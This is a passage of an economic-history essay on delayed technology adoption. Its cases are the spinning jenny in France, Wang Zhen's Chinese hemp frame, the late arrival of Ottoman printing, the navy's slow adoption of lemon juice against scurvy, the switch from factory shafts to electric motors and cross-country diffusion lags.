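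The critics have shown that low wages alone do not prove that the jenny lost money in France. But their estimated return of 53.5% is hard to reconcile with what happened. If it was right, thousands of women passed up a machine that would have repaid them within two years, even though officials were promoting it. Perhaps few could find 311 days' wages in advance, or sell three times as much yarn without lowering its price. Spinners in Normandy, the main French cotton region, also had to pay for more cotton before they could make more yarn, because they bought their own cotton and sold the yarn themselves. In Lancashire, manufacturers usually supplied the cotton and took back the yarn.

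Prices therefore explain why the English took up the jenny first better than they explain why the French hardly took it up at all.

### China's spinning frame

China had a spinning machine more than four centuries before Hargreaves. In a farming handbook of 1313, the official Wang Zhen described a large frame with 32 spindles that made hemp thread and could be driven by a water-wheel. Allen says the machine never came into general use and later disappeared, and suspects that hand work was cheaper.

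The historian Mark Elvin offered a broader explanation. According to *The Pattern of the Chinese Past(VI)* (2009), a reader's notes on his 1973 book, Elvin argued that China built the world's first mechanised industry between the 10th and 14th centuries. In his account, progress then slowed because people settled new frontier land, overseas trade shrank and philosophers lost interest in studying nature systematically. He proposed a "high-level equilibrium trap" to explain why progress did not recover.

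*The High-level Equilibrium Trap*, a critical study of the idea, explains how the trap is supposed to work. The amount of farmland is fixed, so each extra worker adds less food than the one before. Families get more from the land by finding better combinations of the tools, fertilisers and methods they already know, but the population grows until it eats the extra food. Once they have found the best combination, the harvest only just feeds everybody, so nobody has anything to spare for machines, and labour is so plentiful that machines can hardly compete with it.

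The same study points out a serious flaw in Elvin's model, which assumes that techniques do not change and so can't explain why nobody invented better ones. Other historians dispute the claim that there was no surplus. Kang Chao argued that the whole population could live at bare subsistence only if people shared food almost perfectly equally, which no society does. Victor Lippit estimated that about 30% of rural output was surplus, much of which went to landlords, moneylenders and the state. So there was money to invest, and the question is why the people who had it did not spend it on machines. Philip Huang added that some useful innovations were cheap and would have made each worker more productive without replacing anyone.

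Elvin's point about cheap labour doesn't depend on the rest of the model. A farming family has to feed its members whether or not they spin, so in the slack season it may accept less for a day's spinning than any hired worker would earn. When labour is that cheap, a machine that replaces it can't save much money. With the English figures used earlier, a jenny would not save enough to cover its repairs if a spinner's day were worth less than about 1¼ pence.

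*The High-level Equilibrium Trap* also describes Elvin's explanation of the cotton trade in particular. Chinese merchants had money and understood demand, but they could buy all the cloth they wanted in efficient local markets, so they had no need to learn how it was made. The families who made it knew the work but had little money, and for many of them it was a sideline. A merchant who wanted to sell more bought from more families. This account fits the contrast between Normandy and Lancashire fairly well, and it would apply even if a machine could have been profitable.

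None of this settles what happened to the hemp frame. Elvin thought the trap formed gradually between the 14th and 18th centuries, so it would be a poor explanation if the frame disappeared soon after 1313. A change of fibre might explain as much as wages do. Cotton became the everyday cloth of China in the centuries after Wang Zhen wrote, and a spinner has to draw out its short fibres while twisting them. The frame only twisted long strands of hemp, so it could not spin cotton. If the change of fibre is why the frame fell out of use, people gave up a machine that no longer suited their work rather than rejecting one that would have helped them.

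In the early 20th century, according to Elvin, Chinese boats carried most goods more cheaply than railways did on comparable routes, so merchants had good reason to use them. But sensible choices like this can hold back a new technology, which often improves only if somebody uses it while it is still worse than the old one. Allen makes a similar point about cotton. Samuel Crompton built his spinning mule by adding rollers to the jenny, and by 1850 the mule was profitable in many countries where the jenny would not have been. Those countries did not have to buy jennies first, because England had already done so.

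### Gaps in the records

Finley's explanation fails for the water-mill because the Romans did use it. Indian spinners would probably have been right to keep their wheels because the machine would not have paid, so their case fails one of the four tests for an unexploited capability. The spinning jenny in France is the only case here that might pass all four. It worked, and the French knew about it but mostly did not use it. Whether it would have paid is still disputed.

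The Chinese frame is harder to judge, partly because the evidence is thin. Wang Zhen's handbook shows that he knew of the machine, but not how many workshops had one or when they stopped using it. Historians who relied on texts to study the Roman mill had the opposite problem, since mills were common in a period when few people wrote about them. In both cases, written records are a poor guide to how widely the machines were used. Surveys of AI use can mislead in a similar way if they miss unofficial use.

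A better check is to look for unintentional traces, such as millstones or the limescale from the watermills at Barbegal. If these are missing too, the machine may have been rare, or it may have been made of wood that has since rotted.

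## How rulers and navies delayed printing and the cure for scurvy

French spinners may have been right that a jenny cost too much, but price is a weaker explanation for two other delays. Jewish refugees from Spain set up a Hebrew press in Istanbul in 1493, but nobody there published a printed book in Ottoman Turkish, the language of the empire's government, until 1729. James Lancaster, an English sea captain, kept his crew fairly healthy with lemon juice in 1601, but the Royal Navy did not adopt it as a general remedy for scurvy until 1795.

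Historians often attribute the delay in printing to powerful people who had something to lose. The delay in adopting the cure for scurvy needs a different explanation, because nobody in the navy gained from the disease.

### What a ruler gains and loses

Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010) argue in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* that the sultans blocked printing because it threatened their tax revenue. In their model, a ruler taxes the people's surplus but loses some of the revenue because people resist paying and collectors steal. People resist less if they believe the ruler has a right to rule or if they fear him, so the sultans supported religious scholars, who encouraged loyalty, and soldiers, who supplied force. One such scholar, the empire's chief jurist, ruled in the 16th century that a tithe, literally a tenth of the harvest, could lawfully be as much as half.

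Suppose a ruler gets 20% of a surplus of 100, and a new technology raises the surplus to 110. If the ruler's share stays the same, revenue rises from 20 to 22. But if the technology weakens the scholars and the share drops to 18%, revenue falls to 19.8, although the country is richer. The ruler loses whenever the share falls below about 18.2%.

The model turns this into a formula. Let *θ* measure how productively people may use the technology, from 1 (no use at all) up to *θ*\* (the best possible use). The surplus is *S*₀*θ* and the ruler's share is *β*₀e^(*γθ*), so

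revenue = *β*₀*S*₀ × *θ* × e^(*γθ*).

The number *γ* is the technology's effect on legitimacy, and it is negative if the technology undermines the ruler. Allowing slightly more use raises revenue only while 1 + *γθ* is above zero, which leaves three possibilities:

- If *γ* is above −1/*θ*\*, revenue keeps rising and the ruler allows every use.
- If *γ* is between −1 and −1/*θ*\*, revenue rises and then falls. The ruler allows uses up to *θ* = −1/*γ* and forbids the rest.
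- If *γ* is below −1, any use at all loses money, and the ruler bans the technology.

For example, if free use would double the surplus and *γ* is −0.8, the ruler does best by stopping at *θ* = 1.25. Revenue is then about 2% higher than without the technology, whereas free use would make it about 10% lower.

Ease of enforcement matters as well. Officials can enforce a ban on one script by glancing at a page, but to enforce a list of forbidden titles they have to know what is in every book. In Europe, a printer in trouble could also move to a neighbouring state.

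Coşgel and colleagues think printing in Arabic script, which Ottoman Turkish used, had a strongly negative *γ*. Students learned from a scholar in person, and earned the right to pass on a text by reading it aloud and showing that they understood it. Printed books would have let people learn without the scholars. European rulers had less to fear, because they had relied less on the Church since the late 13th century, and universities had already built a book trade outside the monasteries. By 1480 western Europe had more than 110 presses. The scribes' guild of Paris delayed printing there by only 20 years.

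### Why firearms came quickly

The Ottomans adopted guns quickly, so a general dislike of foreign inventions can't explain their delay in adopting printing. They encountered firearms in the 1380s, and within a few decades the Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, had begun using them. By the middle of the 16th century, most Janissaries carried them. The Ottomans also hired foreign experts to improve their artillery.

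In the model, guns raise the surplus through conquest. They also make *γ* positive, because soldiers helped to collect taxes and armed men are harder to refuse. The exception, the provincial cavalry, also fits the model fairly well. It got firearms later, partly because early guns were awkward on horseback and partly because the government wanted to limit the number of weapons in the countryside.

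The model also needs to explain why the sultan changed course in the 1720s. In *Political Legitimacy and Technology Adoption*, published a year after their first paper, Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2011) give the ruler two sources of legitimacy instead of one. They multiply the technology's effect on each source by that source's importance and add the results. The ruler accepts the technology if the total is positive. He also accepts it if the total is only slightly negative, because extra taxes and better defence against foreign enemies can make up for a small loss.

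Suppose printing has an effect of −1 on scholars' power to legitimise the ruler and no effect on that of local notables, and the ruler will accept a weighted total no lower than −0.5. If scholars have a weight of 0.8, the total is −0.8 and the ruler refuses printing, but if their weight falls to 0.3, the total is −0.3 and the ruler accepts it.

In the 17th century a few families came to dominate the top religious posts, and corruption damaged the scholars' reputation. Meanwhile the government relied more and more on local notables to collect taxes, whose standing didn't depend on controlling what people read. The 2011 paper describes a similar pattern in Russia, where landowning nobles in the bureaucracy had reason to resist industry. Russia industrialised in the last two decades of the 19th century, after landowners had become less dominant in government.

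The weakness of this argument is that nobody has measured *γ*. The economists infer that printing threatened the sultan largely from the fact that the Ottomans did not print, and a model with a free parameter can fit almost any delay. The contrast with firearms is better evidence, because we can tell that guns strengthen an army without looking at whether the Ottomans adopted them.

### The ban that nobody can find

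Many histories report that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and that his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death. Coşgel and colleagues concede that nobody has established that this edict was real, but they think some severe restriction existed. They cite the permission to print from the 1720s, with its promise that printing will be "unveiled like a bride and will not again be hidden". In the 2011 paper they go further and treat the absence of printed books as proof of a ban, which is circular because the ban is supposed to explain the absence.

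Blair (2023) describes how the historian Kathryn Schwartz, a former student of Blair's, searched for the edict. Various histories mention four bans, but Schwartz found only two decrees about printing, and neither prohibited it. The first, from 1588, ordered officials not to hinder European merchants selling printed books in Arabic. The second, from 1727, authorised İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam from Transylvania, to print in Istanbul.

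Schwartz traced the story of the ban back to André Thevet, a French traveller who knew no Arabic and published it in 1584 without giving evidence. The Italian count Luigi Marsigli, who had lived among the Janissaries as a prisoner and spoke their language, wrote that the Turks did not print but that no prohibition stopped them. Blair and Zeghal (2025), in *Kathryn Schwartz, Book Historian of the Modern Middle East*, report her explanation that Thevet's version lasted because it suited both Europeans who thought the East inferior and Egyptian nationalists who wanted credit for a new age of print.

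Jewish printers in Istanbul may still have faced a narrower restriction on using Arabic type. Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, agrees that the archives contain no trace of the edict, but cites several reports that these printers were not free to use it. A French naturalist who visited in the 1540s and a later Czech traveller both wrote this. In 1634 Jacob Roman, a Jewish book collector who hoped to start a press in the city, decided to print his Arabic text in Hebrew letters "because the Turks do not want it" in Arabic type. His letter is probably the best evidence of the three because he had a practical reason to find out, but his words could describe a rule or a lack of customers.

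### Whether readers wanted print

Schwartz's deeper objection was to asking what took the Ottomans so long. In her summary of the 2017 article, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, she calls the question "ahistorical". She argues that people who ask it treat Europe's experience as normal and assume that any society would want presses once it heard of them. She also complains that scholars who stopped believing in the ban kept looking for some other reason why the Ottomans did not print.

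Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, replies that comparing societies is legitimate if historians watch for their own biases. He seems right. Historians can reasonably ask why two neighbours made different choices, provided they accept that one may have had little use for printing.

Some evidence supports that answer. In 1593 the Medici press in Rome printed an Arabic edition of the medical encyclopaedia by Avicenna, a Muslim physician. The French scholar Antoine Galland saw a copy in an Istanbul bookshop in the 1670s. According to Sabev, the bookseller couldn't sell it for a long time, though handwritten copies of the same work were selling at a far higher price. An 18th-century inventory in Florence lists 810 unsold copies of the Avicenna and 1,967 of an Arabic edition of Euclid. Readers may have disliked the errors in European printing more than print itself, but a lower price alone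 did not persuade them to buy these books.

Müteferrika's press sold to a small market too. By Ayalon's count, it printed 16 books, in about 10,000 copies, before Müteferrika died in the 1740s, and only eight more titles were printed in Istanbul by 1800. European printers had produced some 30,000 titles, in 15 to 20 million copies, by 1500. Official permission, a working press and an eager printer were evidently not enough to make printing widespread.

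Coşgel and colleagues blame continued regulation. The government had given Müteferrika and his partner a monopoly and barred them from printing religious books, which were probably the ones most people wanted. It lifted the ban on religious books in 1802, and in the decade after 1831 six new presses published 278 books. Only 60 of those were religious. The other 218 far exceed the 33 books that Coşgel and colleagues count for the whole 18th century, so the ban can't explain most of the increase, though the monopoly may explain more of it.

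Readers also had a good alternative to print in cheap handwritten pamphlets. Shafir's *The Order and Disorder of Communication* describes a 17th-century empire full of them, in which writers argued over whether Muslims were allowed to smoke or pray at the graves of saints. Abd al-Ghani al-Nabulusi, a scholar in Damascus, wrote at least 280 works, and people copied them by hand from Baghdad to Sarajevo. Anyone with pen and paper could copy a text without a workshop or much money.

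A printer had to guess how many copies would sell. Müteferrika's totals average about 600 copies a title, and a printer had to pay for most of the paper and labour before selling any. Schwartz made this point about 19th-century Cairo, as Bordewich (2023) explains in *Rethinking Egypt in the 1870s*. A copyist usually worked for one customer who had already ordered the book, whereas whoever commissioned a print run risked being left with unsold copies.

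Arabic script was also harder to print than Hebrew. Most Arabic letters join to their neighbours and change shape according to their place in a word, so a printer needs many more pieces of type. Titleman, in *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*, cites recent work suggesting that the difficulty of casting and placing this type kept a market from developing. Printing in Arabic was expensive but possible, since printers in Italy had done it by 1514.

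### Scribes and religious scholars

Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, finds that religious scholars and calligraphers, who supposedly had the most to lose from printing, took part throughout the new industry rather than simply opposing it. The religious ruling that approved Müteferrika's press appointed three judges to check its books for mistakes and a sheikh to oversee the proofreading. After his death, senior judges revived the press. When the government opened a new one in 1797, mainly to print textbooks, its first director was a professor from a religious college. Calligraphers made the printed page attractive to people who were used to manuscripts.

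Printing did meet some opposition. In 1747 Baron von Petrasch, an Austrian writer, reported a story that an earlier plan for a press had failed because scribes and scholars feared for the copyists' livelihood. Titleman mentions that scribes later staged a mock funeral for their pens and inkwells. But nobody has shown that the scribes could have stopped a sultan. Marsigli's often-repeated figure of 80,000 copyists in Istanbul is absurd, since by Ayalon's calculation about one breadwinner in three would have been a scribe. It is also unclear whether the copyists had a guild. Ayalon notes that the historian Guy Burak disagrees with the more favourable view of the scholars and argues that those in the official hierarchy did object to printing.

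Başaran's evidence comes from after the government had given permission, so it can't show what scholars would have said in 1500. That permission also excluded Islamic law, commentary on the Qur'an, the sayings of the Prophet and theology. The scholars' authority rested on these subjects, so the press they were helping to run couldn't compete with them where it mattered most.

If there was no ban, the legitimacy model explains less, but it still gives a plausible reason why the government allowed some uses and forbade others in the 1720s, which is the middle case in the formula. It may also explain why minorities could print in their own scripts but apparently not in Arabic. It suggests why no earlier sultan paid for a press, since a ruler with doubts about a technology can fail to support it without banning it. The model does not show that Muslims were eager to print for 240 years and that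 only the sultan stopped them.

Printing easily passes three of the four tests for an unexploited capability. It worked, people in Istanbul knew about it, and Muslims there did not use it. The fourth test is profitability, and printing may fail it for most books, given the cost of type, the risk of unsold stock and the competition from copyists.

If the Ottomans neglected a useful capability, it was probably printing maps. A scribe can copy a text in any handwriting, but a map is useful only if the copyist gets the shapes right. A printer can also engrave a map's lettering along with its coastline, which avoids the need for Arabic type. In the 17th century the scholar Kātib Çelebi complained that without printing it would be hard to reproduce even one page of maps, and Sabev reports that Istanbul had only about fifteen mapmakers to supply its sailors. Müteferrika's first printing experiments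 were maps.

The delay ended in two stages. In the 1720s Müteferrika, who knew the craft, found a partner who had been to France and a grand vizier who liked the idea. Large-scale printing came only in the 19th century, when governments wanted textbooks, newspapers and administrative notices. Schwartz (2015) argues in *Meaningful Mediums* that printing spread in Cairo because officials, businessmen and scholars found it useful for things they already wanted to do. By then they could also use lithography, which prints from an image drawn on stone. It could reproduce handwriting and needed no type, so it removed one of the main obstacles to printing in Arabic script.

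### Lemon juice before and after Lind

Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C, which the body needs to build connective tissue but cannot make. After two or three months on salted meat and ship's biscuit, a sailor's gums swelled and bled, old wounds reopened, and walking became painful. Without fresh food he would eventually die.

Lancaster commanded the first voyage of the East India Company, which left England in 1601 with four ships. According to the account Samuel Purchas published in 1625, Lancaster gave the men on his own ship three spoonfuls of lemon juice every morning for as long as the bottles lasted. When the fleet reached southern Africa, his crew was much healthier than the others. On the other ships, so few sailors could work that merchants took turns at the helm. By then the fleet had lost 105 of its roughly 480 men.

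Nothing in the account suggests that Lancaster withheld juice from the other ships as a test, though people often call this an experiment. His ship may also have differed from them in other ways. The Company carried lemon juice on some later voyages, and its surgeon John Woodall recommended it in a 1617 handbook. Woodall also listed other acids, including sulphuric acid, as substitutes, and the use of lemons declined later in the century.

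The Royal Navy lost many sailors because it did not know how to cure scurvy. In the 1740s Commodore George Anson took about 1,900 men on a voyage around the world, and some 1,400 died, mostly from disease, chiefly scurvy. Of the roughly 185,000 men the navy enlisted in the Seven Years' War, around 134,000 died of disease or went missing, many of them by deserting, and about 1,500 died in battle.

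James Lind, the surgeon of HMS *Salisbury*, compared six remedies for scurvy in May 1747. He chose twelve sick sailors whose cases were as similar as he could find, put them in the same part of the ship and gave them the same basic diet. He divided them into pairs and gave each pair a different remedy.

| Treatment for each man | Result |
|---|---|
| Two oranges and a lemon a day | One man fit for duty after six days, the other the best recovered of the rest |
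| A quart of cider a day | Some improvement after two weeks |
| Elixir of vitriol (diluted sulphuric acid), three times a day | Cleaner mouth, but otherwise little change |
| Vinegar, three times a day | Little change |
| Half a pint of seawater a day | Little change |
| A paste of garlic, mustard seed, horseradish and resins, three times a day | Little change |

The ship ran out of fruit after six days, but by then one of the two men was back at work and Lind soon had the other nursing the rest.

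Lind's trial was unusually good for its time but very small. If none of the treatments had made any difference, the two quickest recoveries would still have been in the same pair one time in 11, and in the citrus pair one time in 66. Lind does not say how he decided which men got the fruit, and he gave seawater to two of the worst cases. Still, a modern doctor with these results and a cheap supply of lemons would have run a larger trial.

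### Why the trial did not settle the matter

Lind published his results in *A Treatise of the Scurvy* in 1753, where they fill a few of more than 400 pages. He did not conclude that scurvy came from a lack of fruit or vegetables, and he disagreed with the physician Johann Bachstrom, who had argued in 1734 that a lack of fresh vegetables was the only cause. Lind thought that damp sea air blocked the pores of the skin, so waste that the body normally sweats out stayed inside and rotted. On this theory, lemons were one remedy among several, and warm, dry air might do as much good.

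Many other doctors thought scurvy was a kind of internal rotting that any acid could check, so vinegar and vitriol seemed like cheap replacements for lemons. In the 1760s the Irish surgeon David MacBride proposed that the body was short of "fixed air", now called carbon dioxide, and that malt extract would supply it by fermenting in the gut. Malt extract was cheap and kept well at sea, but it contained almost no vitamin C. John Pringle, a leading army doctor who became president of the Royal Society, supported MacBride's theory.

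Lind made things worse with his method for preserving fruit. Fresh fruit rots, so he recommended heating the juice gently for hours until it became a thick syrup. Heat and air destroy vitamin C, and storage destroyed more of it. The syrup still tasted sour, so nobody could tell by taste that it had weakened, and Lind apparently never tested it against fresh fruit. Captains who took it to sea reported poor results, which looked like evidence against lemons.

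James Cook's voyages added to the confusion. He sailed in 1768 with malt extract, sauerkraut, Lind's syrup and several other supposed remedies, and lost hardly anyone to scurvy. But he used them all together, stopped often, and made his men eat whatever fresh greens they could find, so his success could support almost any theory. Cook praised the malt and had little faith in the syrup.

The navy had no accepted way to decide between these claims. Every remedy had captains or surgeons who vouched for it, and physicians tended to trust a respectable theory over a count of recovered patients. Someone could have settled the question by repeating Lind's method on a few hundred men, but no institution was responsible for doing so. Lind was well placed to try, because he ran the navy's large hospital at Haslar from 1758. By the third edition of his book, in 1772, he was less confident that any remedy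 was reliable.

### How the navy adopted the cure and partly lost it

The change came from Gilbert Blane, who had been physician to the British fleet in the West Indies during the American War of Independence. Blane kept records of sickness on each ship and became convinced that fresh fruit and lemon juice worked, though he did not know why either. Unlike Lind, he pressed for unboiled juice preserved with some alcohol, and he had influential friends.

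In 1794 HMS *Suffolk* spent 23 weeks sailing to India without calling at a port. Every man received about two-thirds of an ounce of lemon juice a day, mixed with his rum and water. A few developed symptoms of scurvy, but a larger dose cured them, and nobody died of it. Blane joined the board in charge of the navy's medical service in 1795, and the Admiralty agreed that year to supply lemon juice to the fleet. The juice took a few more years to reach every ship. Haslar hospital admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and two in 1806.

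Lemon juice passes the tests for a capability that worked and would have been worth its cost. Fresh juice cured scurvy in 1601 as well as it did in 1795. At the *Suffolk*'s rate, a gallon lasted one man about six months, and it surely cost less than finding and training his replacement. Lancaster carried the juice in bottles, so keeping it usable at sea was probably possible long before Blane. The navy mostly didn't use it, so it passes the fourth test too.

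The third test, that people able to use a capability knew of it, is harder to apply. Naval doctors had all heard that lemons cured scurvy, but they had heard the same about vinegar, vitriol and malt. Having heard of a remedy is not much help if nobody can tell it from those that fail. If the test requires recognising that the remedy works, lemon juice fails it for most of the period between Lancaster and Blane.

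The navy's success did not fix this, because the navy knew that lemons prevented scurvy but not which ingredient did so. In the 1860s it replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from British colonies in the West Indies. Sailors had long used the words "lemon" and "lime" loosely, and limes are at least as sour, so anyone who thought the acid was the cure would have expected them to work. But lime juice has much less vitamin C, and suppliers destroyed most of it when they processed and stored the juice. Few people noticed at first, because steamships had shortened voyages and most crews got fresh food before they could develop scurvy.

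Polar explorers were among the first to suffer. In 1875–76, scurvy broke out on a British Arctic expedition that had brought lime juice, although its sledging parties had mostly left the juice on the ships. The outbreak made it seem that the old cure did not work, and by the end of the century some doctors blamed scurvy on tainted tinned meat. Robert Scott's men got scurvy in the Antarctic in the early 1900s.

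Researchers recovered the answer partly by luck. In 1907 the Norwegians Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich fed guinea pigs on grain while studying another disease, and the animals developed scurvy. Guinea pigs, like people but unlike most mammals, cannot make their own vitamin C, so scientists could now use them to test foods one at a time. In 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues in London found that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective as lemon juice and that preserved lime juice was nearly useless. Chemists identified the vitamin in 1932.

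### Telling refusal from failure to recognise

One way to investigate why an institution ignores a technology is to ask how it would respond to better evidence. If the sultan feared that printing would undermine the scholars, proof that presses could fill a city with cheap books would have worried him more. But a large, careful trial of lemon juice would probably have persuaded the navy, because everyone involved wanted healthy sailors.

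Opponents of a technology often say they doubt it works, so their stated reasons can mislead. Their motive is also hard to infer from the restriction itself, because a rule that protects their interests may have a legitimate purpose too. Errors in a printed Qur'an really offended readers, and a licensing rule for medical AI may protect patients as well as doctors' incomes. It is more informative to look at who would lose from the technology and whether they accept it once that loss disappears. Ottoman scholars worked with a press that didn't print religious books, which suggests that their objections, where they had any, were at least partly about their own authority.

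The two causes can also work together. MacBride's malt had powerful supporters, and a physician who had staked his reputation on one theory had some reason not to examine another closely. But such an interest is much weaker than a ruler's fear of losing taxes. Blane overcame it with a seat on a board and one long voyage, without having to compensate anybody.

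## How long adoption takes and when a delay becomes a standing gap

American factory owners took more than 40 years to switch to electric motors, even though they could see that the motors worked and no ruler or learned profession stood in their way. Electricity first drove factory machines in about 1883, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). Motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929. Most of the benefit also came late. In the figures Devine uses, manufacturing output per hour of work rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919, and by 72% over the next ten years.

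In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had not visibly raised productivity. The economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in David, 2000, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*). David argued that computers, like motors, would deliver their full productivity gains only once businesses had reorganised around them.

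### Why a new engine in an old factory changed little

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the whole length of each floor. Belts connected these to shorter shafts, and more belts connected the shorter shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts ran all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole building. Engineers of the time estimated that turning the shafts alone used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

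The first electric factories kept all of this. Their owners replaced the steam engine with a big motor belted to the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The motors let the mill draw power from a dam upriver, but the work inside went on as before.

In the 1890s some manufacturers began to use "group drive", in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. They could now shut down one department while the others worked, and they typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. Devine found that fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so this saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

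The big gain came from "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. With no shafts overhead, a manufacturer could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, lift heavy parts with travelling cranes, and move one machine without stopping the rest. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 to 30% with the same machines, workers and floor space. Manufacturers who were pleased with their motors were probably the most likely to report on them, so the average gain may have been smaller. But even a 5% gain would have been worth several times as much as the coal.

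Unit drive also cost more to install. Each motor had to be large enough for its machine's heaviest load, whereas a group's machines rarely peaked together and could share a smaller motor. Unit drive therefore needed five to seven times as much total motor capacity as group drive. Engineers were still defending group drive in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine ran its old shafts from an electric motor until 1962.

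### Why owners waited

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, think most owners who delayed were being sensible. Their old plants still worked, and replacing a serviceable building to get rid of its shafts would have lost money. This changed as the price of electricity from utilities fell sharply in real terms after 1914–17, and as firms invested heavily in new plants in the 1920s, many with a single storey and a motor on every machine. Annual growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) rose from less than 1% over the previous three decades to more than 5% between 1919 and 1929.

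Electricity was only one cause of the faster productivity growth. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier, and workers changed jobs less often. Ford's assembly line spread in the same years. David and Wright argue that these changes reinforced one another. They also show that productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, as one would expect from a general-purpose technology, though expensive labour would also have affected every industry.

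By the four tests for an unexploited capability, an owner who kept a sound shaft-driven mill in 1905 was not neglecting electricity, because rebuilding would not have paid, but an owner who built a new shaft-driven mill in 1925 may well have been. The speed of adoption therefore depended partly on how long buildings lasted. If factories stand for 40 years and only new ones get unit drive, three-quarters of factories will still lack it after ten years, even if every owner knows what it can do.

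### Steam, and the dip before the gain

Steam spread even more slowly. *Electrical Systems in Retrospect and Prospect* reports that steam took a hundred years to overtake water power in America, finally doing so in 1870. It then led for only fifty years. But most of the time between Newcomen's engine of 1712 and the steam-powered factories of 1870 was not an adoption lag, because Newcomen's engine could pump water but could not turn a mill's machinery smoothly and was far too heavy for a ship or a locomotive. People were waiting for better engines as well as better factories.

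David says a general-purpose technology may also need new equipment, skills, forms of organisation, kinds of legal property, regulations and habits of mind. He thinks putting these in place typically takes decades and warns that some of the money spent on this will go to approaches that fail.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the effect of this on official statistics the "productivity J-curve", because on a graph measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a letter J. Suppose a firm with 1,000 staff sells $100 million of services a year. It takes 50 people off their usual jobs to redesign its work around a new technology, and sales fall to $95 million. Measured productivity falls by 5%, because statisticians don't count the new procedures as output, even though they are valuable. When the redesign is finished, the 50 people go back to their jobs and sales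 rise to $110 million. Measured productivity rises by 16%, which overstates the improvement, because part of the rise is a return on the earlier, uncounted work.

The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss a technology just because productivity hasn't risen yet, but it isn't evidence that productivity will rise. A firm that was wasting its money would have the same dip. Computers are a mixed case. American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, as David had hoped, but it slowed again from the mid-2000s, and computers never produced a decade of productivity growth like the 1920s.

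### Measuring the delay across countries

Motors in American factories are a single case, and people remember it partly because it makes a good story. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) provides a broader estimate. It covers 15 technologies, including ships, railways, telephones, electricity and the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

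Nobody wrote down the year in which each technology arrived in each country, so the economists had to infer it. They had yearly figures such as the tonnage of a country's steam and motor ships. In their model, use of a technology grows quickly at first, because the first few versions of it add a lot, and more slowly later. Once they have allowed for national income and a steady trend, the remaining growth follows

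ln(*t* − *T*),

where *t* is the current year and *T* is the year of adoption. The slope of this curve is 1/(*t* − *T*), so it is five times as steep ten years after adoption as it is after fifty. A country whose curve is still steep and bending must have started recently.

An earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), uses ships as an example. The first American patent for a steamboat dates from 1788. The curves imply that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959, so the lags after the patent range from 25 to 171 years.

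The method often fails. For nearly a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, the estimated adoption date was more than ten years before the invention, and the economists left these out. They also assumed that the curve has the same basic shape everywhere as in the United States, whose data they trusted most. In the 2008 version, the remaining lags averaged 47 years with a standard deviation of 39, and differences between technologies accounted for three times as much of the variation as differences between countries.

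The 45 years is also not quite an adoption lag. Comin and Hobijn measure from a technology's invention, which may be long before anyone could use it profitably, to its arrival in a country, which may be long before most people there have it. The starting date also depends on what counts as the invention. A newer study dates the electric car to a General Motors prototype of 1973 and gets a lag of 37 years, but a generous use of the same rule could date the steam engine to Hero of Alexandria.

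### Whether the lags are shrinking

Comin and Hobijn found that countries had adopted newer technologies faster than older ones throughout the two centuries, so the trend began long before the internet. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, economists at the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization, extend the data to mobile networks and green energy in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* (2026). They estimate an average lag of 41 years across 31 technologies and 139 countries. They also estimate how intensively developing countries use each technology once they have it, compared with rich ones. This table shows some of their results.

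| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag (years) | Intensity of use in developing countries, relative to rich ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 62% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

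Across the whole sample, the adoption lag shrinks by about 1.1% for each year later a technology was invented, so it halves roughly every 62 years. If this trend continued to 2022, when ChatGPT was released, a technology invented then would have a lag of about eight years.

The recent figures probably exaggerate the speed-up. The data end in 2023, so a technology from 2009 could not have a lag of more than 14 years, and countries that were slow to get it may be missing from the sample. Three of the four shortest lags are also for generations of mobile network, for which Fink and colleagues count everyone a network covers, whether or not they own a phone. Solar power, which needed decades of cost reductions, took longer than the telephone.

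Still, PCs and the internet spread far faster than cars or electricity. Both have been around for decades, long enough for slow-adopting countries to appear in the data, so the difference is hard to dismiss.

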